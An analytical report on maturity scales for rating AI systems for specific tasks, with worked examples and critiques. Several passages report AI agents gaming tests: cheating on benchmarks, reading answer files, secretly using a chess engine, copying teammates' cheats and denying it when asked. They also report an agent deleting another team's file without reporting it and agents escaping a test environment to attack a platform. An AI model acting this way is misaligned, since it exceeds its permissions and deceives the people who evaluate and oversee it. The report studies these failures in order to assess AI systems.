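|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence | High confidence in the accuracy figure | High confidence in accuracy and uncertainty | Performance characterization |
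| Robustness | Ignored | Measured in one respect | Measured in several respects | Continuous testing | Bias and robustness quantification |
| Bias | Ignored | Some consideration | Well defined | Active effort, with minimal error | Bias and robustness quantification |
| Transparency | Black box | Coarse mental model | Useful mental model | Accurate mental model | Transparency |
| Security | Unknown | Awareness of weaknesses | Measured weaknesses | Confidentiality and high confidence in integrity | Safety and security |
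| Safety | Unknown | Basic guardrails | Broad measures against misuse | Full coverage and tracking of possible misuse | Safety and security |
| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task | Usability |

The most visible change is the merging of dimensions, but some levels also became stricter. In 2024, a system needed an uncertainty estimate only for level 4 of performance, while the later paper requires one from level 3. Confidentiality is also now required from level 3 instead of level 4, so a system that sends its users' questions to an outside company can no longer reach level 3 for safety and security.

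The meaning of some levels also changed. In 2024, the top level for bias required minimal error, so it depended partly on how biased the system was. The later version instead rates the evidence about the bias. The security criteria changed in the opposite direction, from letting a developer reach higher levels by finding and measuring weaknesses in 2024 to mostly requiring protective measures in the later version.

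The poster's example rates ChatGPT 3.5 for high-consequence settings on ScienceQA, a public set of science questions. In the later paper, the target task is answering questions on nuclear science, and ScienceQA counts only as a test on a related task. The later paper thus sets a stricter standard for what counts as evidence for a specific use. This is probably the most important difference between the two versions for anyone who wants to know whether a system suits their own job.

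### Known performance and good performance

Performance characterization is the dimension closest to the PCMM. A system is at level 1 if its performance is unknown. It can reach level 2 with results from related tasks, but level 3 requires results for the target task and at least one relevant measure of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires a measure of uncertainty, and the 2024 version described this level as high confidence in both the accuracy figure and the uncertainty.

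None of these levels requires the system to perform well. A chatbot that answers 95% of general science questions correctly but has not been tested on nuclear questions stays at level 2. Another that scores only 40% could reach level 3 if the test used nuclear questions and included a suitable estimate of uncertainty.

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which researchers at Los Alamos put 1,239 questions on nuclear engineering to nine language models. Of these questions, 750 were yes-or-no, 206 required a number and 283 required a few words. The researchers ran the test three times for each model.

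OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had the best overall result, at 79%. Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model, had the worst, at 35%, and got only about six of the 206 numerical questions right. Few analysts would want to use Mistral, but an assessor who relied on this test alone would have to give both models the same level for performance characterization, because the test provides the same kind and amount of evidence about each.

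Even the poor result is useful, because an analyst who knows that a model fails on nearly all numerical questions can avoid asking it any. With an untested model, the analyst would have to guess which questions to avoid. Developers also learn what to improve.

Users may mistake "level 3" for a mark out of four, as users of the PCMM often did. Steinmetz and colleagues propose presenting the TCMM alongside information about the system's performance. This is essential, because from the level alone, a user learns only that someone else knows how well the system performs. A label such as "Level 3, 35% correct" makes it clear that the level is not a recommendation.

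### The other four dimensions

Bias and robustness quantification covers systematic errors and how well the system handles unusual or altered inputs. A simple robustness test for a chatbot is to rephrase each question and see whether the answer changes. A system is at level 1 if nobody has done such work or if the work doesn't meet the criteria for level 2. It can reach level 2 with studies on other tasks and some warnings to users. As with performance, higher levels require results relevant to the target task. The 2024 version also distinguished between measuring robustness in several respects (level 3) and testing it continuously (level 4).

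Transparency is how well users can understand why the system produces its outputs. In the 2024 version, the levels describe how good the user's "mental model" is, meaning their idea of how the system behaves and when it is likely to be wrong. At the lowest level, the system is a black box and users have no mental model. At higher levels, they have a coarse, useful or accurate one. The system might help users understand it by explaining its answers or citing sources. Specialists can also examine the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, if the developer makes them available.

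For safety and security, the paper sets out these criteria:

- **Level 1:** The developers have not considered safety or security.
- **Level 2:** The system has some guardrails against misuse and some security measures, though users may not know the details. It may not keep their information confidential.
- **Level 3:** The guardrails are strong, and parties that the user trusts are responsible for security. User inputs and system replies stay confidential, and the sources of the training data are known.
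- **Level 4:** The guardrails stop even sophisticated attempts at misuse, and testers have confirmed this by "red teaming", which means attacking the system deliberately. Trusted parties deal with all known threats and look for new ones. They also control the training data and closely maintain confidentiality.

Guardrails range from a general warning on the screen to software that blocks certain replies. The level of guardrails a system needs depends on the target task. Misuse is a bigger worry for a public chatbot, while a national security agency may care more about outsiders tampering with its system.

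Usability also has a full set of criteria:

- **Level 1:** There is no user interface, or only one meant for developers.
- **Level 2:** A basic interface meets some of the user's needs, and there is some training or documentation.
- **Level 3:** The developers have fully tested the system and its interface for usability, and have used the results to improve them. Documentation and training are comprehensive, and the developers consider feedback from users.
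- **Level 4:** The interface adapts to the individual user, the training and documentation focus on the user task, and the developers have a process for continuous improvement.

An assessor can't easily rate usability until the system has an interface and a way of working with it, which Steinmetz and colleagues associate with technology readiness level 4 and above. The tests can be small, since watching a few people try to do the task can uncover many of the problems.

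By these criteria, the TCMM differs from the PCMM more than its format suggests. The first two dimensions mainly rate what people know about the system, while usability and the combined safety and security dimension mostly rate the system's own qualities. A chatbot with terrible accuracy could still do very well on performance characterization, but one that fails against every sophisticated attempt at misuse can't reach level 4 for safety and security, however carefully somebody has documented its failures. Transparency falls between the two groups, because users learn more about a system if its design lets them examine it.

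A user therefore has to read the five levels differently depending on what is being rated. A 3 for usability is a favorable rating of the interface, while a 3 for performance characterization means that there is a result worth looking up.

### How to score a system

An expert who knows the system first specifies the user task and the target task, then scores each dimension separately. To reach a level, the system must meet all the criteria for it, so strong documentation doesn't make up for the lack of a usability test. If a system has several uses, each may need its own rating.

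Steinmetz and colleagues' instruction to assign only the "lowest level entirely satisfied" is badly worded. If a chatbot meets every criterion for levels 2 and 3 of usability, the lowest level it entirely satisfies is 2, so under a literal reading its extra testing and documentation would not raise its rating.

The rule most sensibly means that a system gets the highest level for which it meets all the criteria, including those for the levels below. This matches the PCMM, where the criteria explicitly accumulate. It also fits the published examples, one of which gives level 3 for performance to a system whose test results would easily satisfy level 2. The paper's wording may refer to the level of the weakest criterion. If a system's documentation is good enough for level 3 but its interface only for level 2, the system gets level 2 under either wording.

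The assessor can still note any criteria that the system meets at a higher level. The PCMM uses fractional scores for this, but notes are more useful because a score of 2.5 does not show which of the level 3 criteria are unmet. However, people are likely to copy the level into a slide or a purchasing form without the notes.

### ChatGPT for nuclear science questions

In the first worked example, the nonproliferation analyst asks ChatGPT about nuclear science while reading reports of site visits. The rating applies to GPT-4-Turbo without web access. OpenAI has long since replaced this model, so the example illustrates the method but is not a guide to current chatbots.

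| Dimension | Level | Main reasons | Criteria met at a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | Results on general tests, none on nuclear science; no uncertainty estimates for users | None noted |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | Studies on other tasks; some warnings to users | None noted |
| Transparency | 1 | Private weights; no citations | Explanations on request |
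| Safety and security | 2 | Inputs go to a third party; private training data | Advanced guardrails and red teaming |
| Usability | 3 | Intuitive interface, useful documentation and options to customise | None noted |

The evidence for performance was the model's place in two public rankings, 32nd on ScienceQA and 50th on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different chatbots. Neither test was about nuclear science. Rankings are also a poor basis for deciding how far to rely on an answer, because a model in 32nd place could be right 95% of the time or 60%, depending on its competitors.

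Steinmetz and colleagues say the model's rating was limited partly by a lack of relevant tests. But they also mention NuclearQA, a set of 100 questions written by experts. The model's results on it were missing, and they suggest that having them would improve the rating.

Similarly, researchers had studied the model's biases and its robustness to unusual inputs, but not in work directly relevant to the task. ChatGPT did warn users about some specific problems, such as its lack of training data after a certain date. That warning would help an analyst who asks about a recent inspection, but it would not show whether the model is less accurate on some types of reactor than on others.

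Transparency is at level 1 because outsiders can't examine the weights. ChatGPT could explain an answer when asked, which counts towards level 2, but a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. ChatGPT also could not cite sources for specific claims. This is probably the bigger problem for the analyst, a nonproliferation specialist who could easily check a reference to a reactor manual but is unlikely to study a model's weights. If inaccessible weights alone are enough to keep a system at level 1, a newer chatbot with excellent citations might get the same rating, with the citations recognized only in the notes.

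ChatGPT's rating for safety and security is level 2. It had advanced guardrails, and OpenAI had tested them through red teaming, but under the scoring rule, strong protection against misuse cannot compensate for failing other criteria. The system failed all three of the other criteria for level 3: OpenAI was not a trusted party in this example, the analyst's questions left the analyst's own organisation, and the sources of the training data were private. Confidentiality matters a lot in this task because even the wording of a question might reveal which site the analyst was looking at.

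The level 3 rating for usability seems generous, and a stricter assessor might have given level 2. The criteria require full usability testing, followed by improvements based on the results. Steinmetz and colleagues mention the intuitive interface, documentation, customisation and user feedback, but no test with analysts or anyone doing similar work. They do recognise that ease of use is not enough, and say the lack of transparency and explanation could be a major barrier to calibrated trust.

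NuclearQAv2 would now provide some of the missing evidence for newer models. Michal Kucer, who co-wrote the TCMM paper, also worked on this test. In the results from Yuchi and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 72% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 79%. The questions are about nuclear engineering, so they are much closer to the analyst's task than those in ScienceQA.

It is less clear whether these results would be enough for level 3, which also requires a measure of uncertainty. Yuchi and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for each of the two models, but this covers only the variation between the three runs. With a different set of 1,239 questions of the same kind, the result could plausibly have been about two points higher or lower. Neither figure helps the analyst judge a particular answer. Steinmetz and colleagues marked ChatGPT down for not giving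 uncertainty estimates to users who ask scientific questions, so they might want the chatbot to give a confidence level with each reply.

The questions also differ from the analyst's. Yuchi and colleagues based them on a single textbook and used an older language model to write some of them. All have short answers, and a numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 15% of the reference. That margin is reasonable for a textbook exercise, where people may round differently, but could be too wide for judging whether a country has declared all of its uranium. The original NuclearQA includes long, open-ended questions that are probably closer to the analyst's work, but experts have to grade the answers, and with only 100 questions the result is less precise. An assessor should ideally use both and add some questions from real site visits.

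### PhaseNet for earthquakes in Italy

The second example is a research tool for seismologists. An earthquake or explosion sends out a fast primary wave and a slower secondary wave. To locate the event and work out its cause, an analyst must first mark when each wave reached the sensors, a step called phase picking. The tool does this with an ensemble, a group of models that process the same recording. The models are based on PhaseNet, a neural network for phase picking, and were trained on INSTANCE, a collection of recordings from Italy. The target task is to pick phases for events in Italy from stored rather than live recordings.

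| Dimension | Level | Main reasons | Criteria met at a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 3 | Results for the target task, with uncertainty estimates from the ensemble | None noted |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 1 | No measure of robustness | Known sources of bias; a measure of bias in the data |
| Transparency | 2 | Users have the weights and details of the training | None noted |
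| Safety and security | 1 | No guardrails; nobody has considered security | Public training data |
| Usability | 1 | An interface for developers only | A simple interface is available |

The ensemble does better than ChatGPT on performance because somebody tested it on the right task and measured the uncertainty. An analyst can trust the result more when most of the models mark a wave's arrival at nearly the same moment than when they disagree by several seconds. ChatGPT lacked this kind of uncertainty estimate, which applies to each recording and not just to the system's average performance.

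But the test recordings came from a subset of INSTANCE, which the developers also used for training, so the result is weaker evidence about recordings from new sensors or noisier sites. An analyst in Nevada also could not reuse the level 3 rating, because phase picking there would be a different target task.

The tool's level 1 for bias and robustness shows how merging dimensions loses detail. Researchers had identified some sources of bias and measured bias in the data, which would count towards level 2, but nobody had measured robustness, so the combined dimension stays at 1. The seven-dimension version would probably have given the tool a higher level for bias than for robustness. Merging also hid a difference for ChatGPT, whose guardrails were better than its confidentiality.

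PhaseNet is more transparent to its users than ChatGPT is. They can inspect its weights and training process, including separate performance figures for different regions. With some effort, an expert can form a rough idea of how the system behaves by changing the inputs and seeing what happens. The rating depends on the users being experts, because someone without training in seismology or machine learning would gain little from the same access.

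The level 1 rating for safety and security is less worrying than it looks, because it is hard to think of a serious way to misuse a tool that marks wave arrivals in old Italian recordings, so guardrails would add little. Security could matter more if a government used the results to detect secret explosions, since somebody might then have a reason to tamper with the system. The rating would be the same for either use, so users must decide whether a low level is a problem for theirs.

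The tool requires users to work with the programming tools Python and PyTorch, but Steinmetz and colleagues think a small amount of technical work would connect it to an existing interface, SeisBench, and raise its usability to level 2. For robustness, they suggest starting by adding noise to the recordings, or altering them in other ways, and measuring the effect. The robustness work should probably come first, because the expected users are experts who can cope with an awkward interface but can't tell by looking at a pick whether a noisy sensor has made it inaccurate.

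## Where general ratings fail for complex systems with a specific task

Few systems have a rating as specific as the TCMM's ratings of ChatGPT and PhaseNet. A buyer is more likely to find a maturity score for the vendor, a result on a public benchmark, or an audit of one component. The buyer must work out what it implies for a particular job. This inference can be wrong because a vendor's products differ from each other, benchmarks differ from the actual job, the parts of a system affect one another, and systems change over time.

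### One company, very different products

A company's maturity score can hide large differences between its products, because each product also depends on choices the company makes for it separately, such as its training data, budget and release date.

One example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score or to appear to have finished a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

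| Developer | Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but a single maturity score for Google, which makes both models, would be the same for each. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but a gap of 55 points is much too large to be due to chance.

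Timing may explain part of the gap. Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September, and Gray Swan's report on Neon is dated 18 November, so Google may have found ways to discourage cheating in between. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated only six days before Neon's, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

The developer's name still helps a buyer somewhat, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. It helps less with other hazards. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. A score for the whole company would also obscure these differences.

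Gray Swan did not compare cheating rates with maturity ratings, so its results can't show whether cheating rates vary less among a more mature company's products. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Good test results and disappointing help

Even an accurate rating of a product may not apply to the user's task. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, because researchers there can compare how well a chatbot does alone with how well people do using it.

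Bean and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, according to a summary in the current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024). Participants either used one of three language models or were in a control group, and had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose an appropriate level of care. The models did well on their own, but participants who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

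Bean and colleagues traced the problem to the conversation, in which participants and models exchanged incomplete information and participants had trouble using the models' suggestions. For example, someone might leave out the symptom that shows a headache is an emergency, or might get four possible diagnoses and pick the wrong one. A test that gives the model a complete description and grades its answer would miss both problems.

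Medical training does not necessarily solve this. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians did not reason significantly better with a language model than with conventional resources, even though the model alone performed well. With so few physicians, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Both studies used models that are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap between the model's performance and the user's may have shrunk. The participants in the larger study also weren't making decisions about their own health, and might have tried harder if they had been. Still, the studies give good reason to test a system with its users before relying on it, because a stronger model would not necessarily make up for details the user leaves out.

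More recent work raises doubts about the test results themselves. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes benchmark scores as proxies for competence. Developers train models to do well on such measures, and a model can sometimes do so without the ability the test should measure.

Cybersecurity tests show how large the error can be. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 leading models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 41.5% under ordinary instructions, which fell to 26.1% after an audit of each run removed the passes that involved cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answers from files in the testing system. Cheating inflated individual models' pass rates by as much as five times.

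A score that a model raised by looking up published answers would badly mislead a buyer who wants the model to find an unknown weakness in new software, because nobody has published that answer. Rankings may also be wrong, since a model that cheats a lot can score higher than a more capable one that doesn't.

Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, a measure of their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after an instruction not to. The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

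A cheating score can depend heavily on the task. In a small experiment reported in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability". The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition that limited "ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts are very few, but such a large change is hard to dismiss.

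The 62.8% rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is therefore also a general test result. It is a good reason to look for cheating, but the rate could be much lower on a particular company's work, with clearer instructions and better checks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes it harder for a buyer to judge how closely the scenarios resemble the intended job.

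### Parts that fail together

Many AI systems now combine a model with a search tool, other software and a person who checks the results. A developer can test each part separately and still miss failures that occur only when the parts work together.

Suppose the nuclear science chatbot searches a library of reports before it answers, and an analyst checks every answer. In separate tests, the analyst catches most of the model's invented facts because they have no source. Then the search tool finds a report that is ten years out of date. The model summarises it accurately and cites it, and the analyst sees a genuine reference and approves the answer. The answer is wrong even though the model and the analyst both performed as they did in the tests.

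Groups of agents can fail in a similar way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing one that had been accepted.

After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. An assessor who rated the reviewer alone might give it the top rating for catching the cheat, even though other agents learned to cheat from the record of the rejected work. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

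Something similar may have happened outside a controlled study in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed what the agents would do with a shared bulletin board.

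#### The CASE critique of maturity models

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that existing maturity models are badly suited to complex systems with a specific task. These models measure whether a company carries out governance activities and how widely, but not whether the methods suit the scale at which the AI acts. Telukunta and colleagues distinguish four scales and match each to an established discipline.

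| Scale | Discipline | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory | The agent drifts away from its goal |
| A group of agents | Complex adaptive systems | One agent's error spreads to others |
| People supervising agents | Cybernetics | People approve actions they can't properly check |
| A large fleet of agents | Reliability engineering | Quality falls without anyone noticing |

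They write a group's total risk as the sum of each agent's own risk, the risk from each pair of agents that interact, and the risks from larger combinations. Tests of single agents measure only the first part. The second part can grow quickly, because 10 agents form 45 pairs and 200 agents form 19,900.

They also define *k* as the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If *k* is 0.5, one failure leads on average to half a failure, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the original. If *k* stays above 1, failures can keep multiplying until something stops them. An agent that rarely fails can still belong to a group with a high *k*, for instance if every other agent copies its output.

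Telukunta and colleagues argue that human supervisors must be able to respond to as many kinds of behaviour as the agents can produce. If a team can handle 20 kinds of problem, and software that sorts and summarises alerts multiplies this by five, the team can supervise agents that produce up to 100 kinds. This limit has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on an average day.

In one hypothetical scenario, a company's IT department uses thousands of agents. One agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records this in a shared memory. Other agents read the record, lock accounts and isolate computers. Staff then receive thousands of plausible alerts and can't see that they all come from one mistake, while the dashboards show every agent as healthy.

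The critique seems right about the models that rate organisations. A company could score well for monitoring on the questionnaire by Dotan and colleagues by having trained staff check every agent regularly under a proper policy, even if nobody watches how the agents affect each other.

The evidence for the framework itself is weaker. Telukunta and colleagues classified 82% of documented failures of deployed agents as involving more than one of their four layers. They also scored 35 public deployments on their own maturity scale, and all 35 fell in the lowest band. Both results rest on public information, which probably covers dramatic failures better than routine ones and leaves out many of a company's internal controls. Because every deployment landed in the same band, the scale also doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

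#### Eighteen organisations without a single path

If the right methods depend on the system, it makes little sense to expect every organisation to progress through the same maturity levels. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* after interviewing eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The interviewees worked in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking, aviation and government. Two of the researchers had previously published a five-level maturity model, but came to think that a single scale hid more than it showed.

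They propose a "health check" for organisations that use generative AI in software engineering. It has eight dimensions with five levels each. Five dimensions describe the system:

- how much authority AI agents have
- how the organisation checks the AI
- how trustworthy the data are
- how well the surrounding software contains the AI
- how easily people can trace and understand what it did

The other three cover governance, human oversight and whether staff keep their skills.

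The other dimensions should fit the amount of authority the AI has, so a higher level is not necessarily better. A company whose agents release software without approval needs strong checks and containment, but the same controls might only slow down a company whose agents suggest a few lines of code. Bosch and colleagues call this idea the alignment hypothesis, and nobody has tested it yet.

The interviewees mostly agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else, but they disagreed on how to establish trustworthiness. Bosch and colleagues sort the interviewees' approaches into four "paradigms": measuring outcomes in use, relying on staged engineering tests, accepting errors within a statistical limit, and containing the AI so that it can do little damage.

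How to assess a system often depends on its task. A developer of airline crew-planning software could keep measuring its results, which works best when feedback arrives within seconds. An architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of continuous driving. A carmaker could hardly confirm that rate by measuring outcomes before release. The architect thought the field did not yet have the tools to show that a system meets such a target.

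A consultant on underwater vehicles described a customer who wanted an operator to press a button and send a vehicle on a mission by itself. The consultant's approach was to break this into "250 constituent parts", take each one seriously and combine them step by step. In one project, engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests, and the earlier results did not cover the new combination. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency stop shut it down.

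Eighteen interviews can show that organisations differ, but not which arrangements work. Bosch and colleagues found many interviewees through their own professional networks and relied mostly on what the interviewees reported. The health check also rates an organisation, so it is more useful for finding mismatches inside a company than for helping a buyer decide which of its products to trust.

### Ratings that age or stay incomplete

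A careful assessment of the whole system can still go out of date when a provider changes the model inside it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, announced on 2 September, was Google's third Flash release in six weeks (Plumb, 2026, *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*). Even the quickest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes weeks, so a rating of a Flash model could have been out of date on the day the rating was published.

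A provider's description of an update may not show whether the old rating still holds. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described "significant leaps" over version 3.7 in software engineering and agent tasks. A buyer could not infer from these gains whether the new model cheats more or less often than the old one.

Buyers can sometimes stay on an older version of a model while they repeat their tests on the new one. They may not have this option when a supplier builds the model into a larger product and updates it without notice.

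Missing information can also prevent an assessor from finishing the rating. For example, ChatGPT's ratings on the TCMM were lower because OpenAI keeps its weights and training data private. The low level was a fair warning that outsiders couldn't check the system, but it was not evidence that the training data were bad.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). When Google announced a cybersecurity version of 3.8 Flash, Pichai cited a success rate above 70% on an internal benchmark for finding weaknesses. Without access to the test, an assessor can't tell how hard it was or whether the model cheated.

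### What general frameworks can still do

A defender of general frameworks could reply that much of this criticism is misplaced. Companies use a framework such as the AI RMF to organise their work, and can get the specifics from a profile or an evaluation of the finished system. The framework gives no overall score, so nobody should treat it as a verdict on a product.

This defence is a good answer to the problem of different products from one company. The framework gives Google and its customers a reason to evaluate each model separately, and by doing so they can discover that one cheats far more than another. The defence is less convincing for maturity models that produce a score, particularly if a vendor advertises it. The defence also assumes that companies carry out the evaluations, and in the survey by Reuel and colleagues, companies were much better at planning such measures than at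 carrying them out.

General frameworks only partly close the gap between how a system performs in tests and how it performs in its actual job. A healthcare profile could include a warning that patients may misunderstand a chatbot, but finding out how often they leave out an important symptom requires watching patients use it. NIST asks organisations to test systems in conditions similar to those of real use. A conscientious hospital would probably take this to include a trial with patients, but a less careful one might decide that a set of realistic medical questions was enough.

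The defence is weakest for failures that arise between parts. An evaluation of the whole system helps only if it includes the other agents, the shared memory and the people who will do the checking, and even then it can cover only a small share of possible combinations. Few buyers could run experiments with thousands of agents, as Vaid did. Limiting the connections may be more practical, for example by keeping rejected work out of the record that other agents can read, or by dividing agents into isolated groups so that an error in one group can't reach the rest. Telukunta and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation. A company can use a general framework to assign this work, but its staff still need to know which connections are dangerous.

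A general framework has an advantage over a rating of one product when models change quickly. A company that keeps an inventory of its systems and a set of test cases from its own work can repeat the tests whenever a supplier releases a new version. The inventory and tests do not give the company access to a supplier's training data or internal tests. It would have to negotiate that access in the contract, choose a more open supplier, or leave part of the assessment blank.

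## How scales take the target task into account

A company can use the TCMM to rate an AI system for a particular job, because assessors specify the target task before they score anything. NIST's profiles also adapt the AI RMF to a setting such as hiring, but they don't produce a rating. In other instruments, the task helps determine how high a rating must be, how broad a claim a developer can make, or how much evidence a decision needs. How an instrument accounts for the task affects how much work a rating takes and what a buyer can compare it with.

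### Rating every system and task separately

The most direct approach is to rate each system separately for each task, but the work grows quickly. A company that uses 4 systems for 25 tasks each would need 100 ratings. Each TCMM rating covers five dimensions, so the company would have to make 500 judgements. If suppliers update the systems every three months, it might have to review 2,000 judgements a year.

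McGregor and colleagues think that people could trust agents across a whole industry only after testing them on thousands of different tasks. They designed the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder so that nobody has to build most of those tests until an agent is good enough to need them. An agent has a separate place on the ladder for each task it supports.

| Level | Name | What the agent should show |
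|---|---|---|
| R0 | Research grade | Some evidence from research benchmarks that it may be able to do the task |
| R1 | Capable | Correct work in usual circumstances |
| R2 | Bounded | It stays within its supported tasks |
| R3 | Confidential, controlled and robust | It protects confidential data, lets the user approve or stop important actions, and copes with unusual circumstances |
| R4 | Secure | It resists attackers, and they can't use it to harm others |
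| R5 | Reliable | It explains its actions and behaves predictably, among other things |

The benchmarking consortium MLCommons plans to develop the benchmark for each level only after an agent has reached the level below, although it can run the three parts of R3 in parallel.

MLCommons illustrates this with four invented agents that manage stock for a small convenience store. InventoryAI scores 95% on a research benchmark but only 54% at R1, because its developer tuned it to that benchmark. BodegaBot, whose developer trained it on data from real shops, scores 90% at R1 and 95% at R2. At R3 it scores 84% for user control but 23% for robustness, so it isn't eligible for R4. Testing all four agents on everything above R0 would take 28 tests, while using the ladder takes only eight. A shopkeeper learns that BodegaBot is the only agent worth considering and that somebody should watch it when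 a delivery fails to arrive.

R0 is therefore more useful for ruling agents out than for approving them.

When McGregor and colleagues published the ladder in December 2025, they had not moved any task from R0 to R1. They looked at existing results for airline booking, retail orders and telephone support, and counted how often an agent passed four runs in a row. This measure is strict, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass four independent runs only about 66% of the time. No agent did well enough on these three tasks. Results on a fourth task, running a vending machine business, might have been good enough but needed a closer look. McGregor and colleagues expected agents to improve soon, so these findings are a poor guide to what agents can do a year later.

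The order of the gates won't suit everyone. A bank may care most about security, but it wouldn't see a security result until an agent had passed every earlier level. McGregor and colleagues reply that an agent that isn't bounded, confidential or robust is unlikely to be secure anyway.

A task on the ladder is also broader than most buyers' own tasks. An agent might be capable at airline booking in general and still mishandle one airline's refund policy. McGregor and colleagues therefore expect buyers to use the ladder to choose a few candidates and then run their own tests.

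### Setting the required level by risk

It takes less work to keep one set of ratings and let the task determine how high they must be. Martin Pilch of Sandia, who later co-wrote the paper on the PCMM, presented an early version of that scale in his 2006 conference slides, *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability*. He argued that nobody can say how much evidence is enough without knowing what a simulation is for, and he labelled the four levels by how much risk the decision-maker could tolerate.

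| Tolerance for risk | Example of use | Work expected on numerical errors | Work expected on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tolerance | Early exploratory studies | Judgement only | Judgement only |
| Some tolerance | Support for design | Explore how the results change with the settings of the calculation | Informal "what if" analysis |
| Risk aversion | Support for formally approving a product | Estimate the errors | Formal analysis, without stating confidence in it |
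| High risk aversion | Formal approval based on the simulation | Establish rigorous limits on the errors | Comprehensive analysis, with explicit confidence |

An engineer comparing rough ideas could thus rely on judgement, while one who wants to approve a component from simulations would need far more. Pilch also suggested that if a project lacks the resources for the expected work, the engineers can tell the decision-maker how much risk comes with the work they have done.

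Each row of this table prescribes the same combination of work for every use with a given tolerance for risk. Setting a separate minimum for each quality is more flexible. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes such a scheme from IRT SystemX, a French research institute, for manufacturers that get simulation models from suppliers. A questionnaire covers five areas: robustness and sensitivity, uncertainty and margins, verification, validation, and use. The minimum score in each area depends on how critical the simulation is, how far the product's design has progressed, and whether engineers will connect the model to others. Connecting models matters because errors that are acceptable in each one can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole. The scheme's main weakness, as the paper points out, is that it relies on self-reported information, which a manufacturer may struggle to verify.

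The same idea could work for AI. Suppose a student and a safety analyst both want to ask ChatGPT about nuclear science. The student is revising for an exam and can check the answers in a textbook. The analyst is judging whether a reactor's cooling system could cope with a failed pump. The table compares the TCMM ratings from the earlier example with minimum levels invented for these two users.

| Dimension | ChatGPT's level | Student's minimum | Safety analyst's minimum |
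|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Transparency | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Usability | 3 | 2 | 2 |

ChatGPT meets all five of the student's minimums but only one of the analyst's, and its good usability doesn't make up for missing the other four. The analyst's employer can also see what is missing, starting with a test on nuclear questions that includes a measure of uncertainty.

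For the analyst, the employer would need to set a minimum accuracy, perhaps 95%, as well as minimum levels, because level 3 for performance characterization doesn't guarantee accurate answers.

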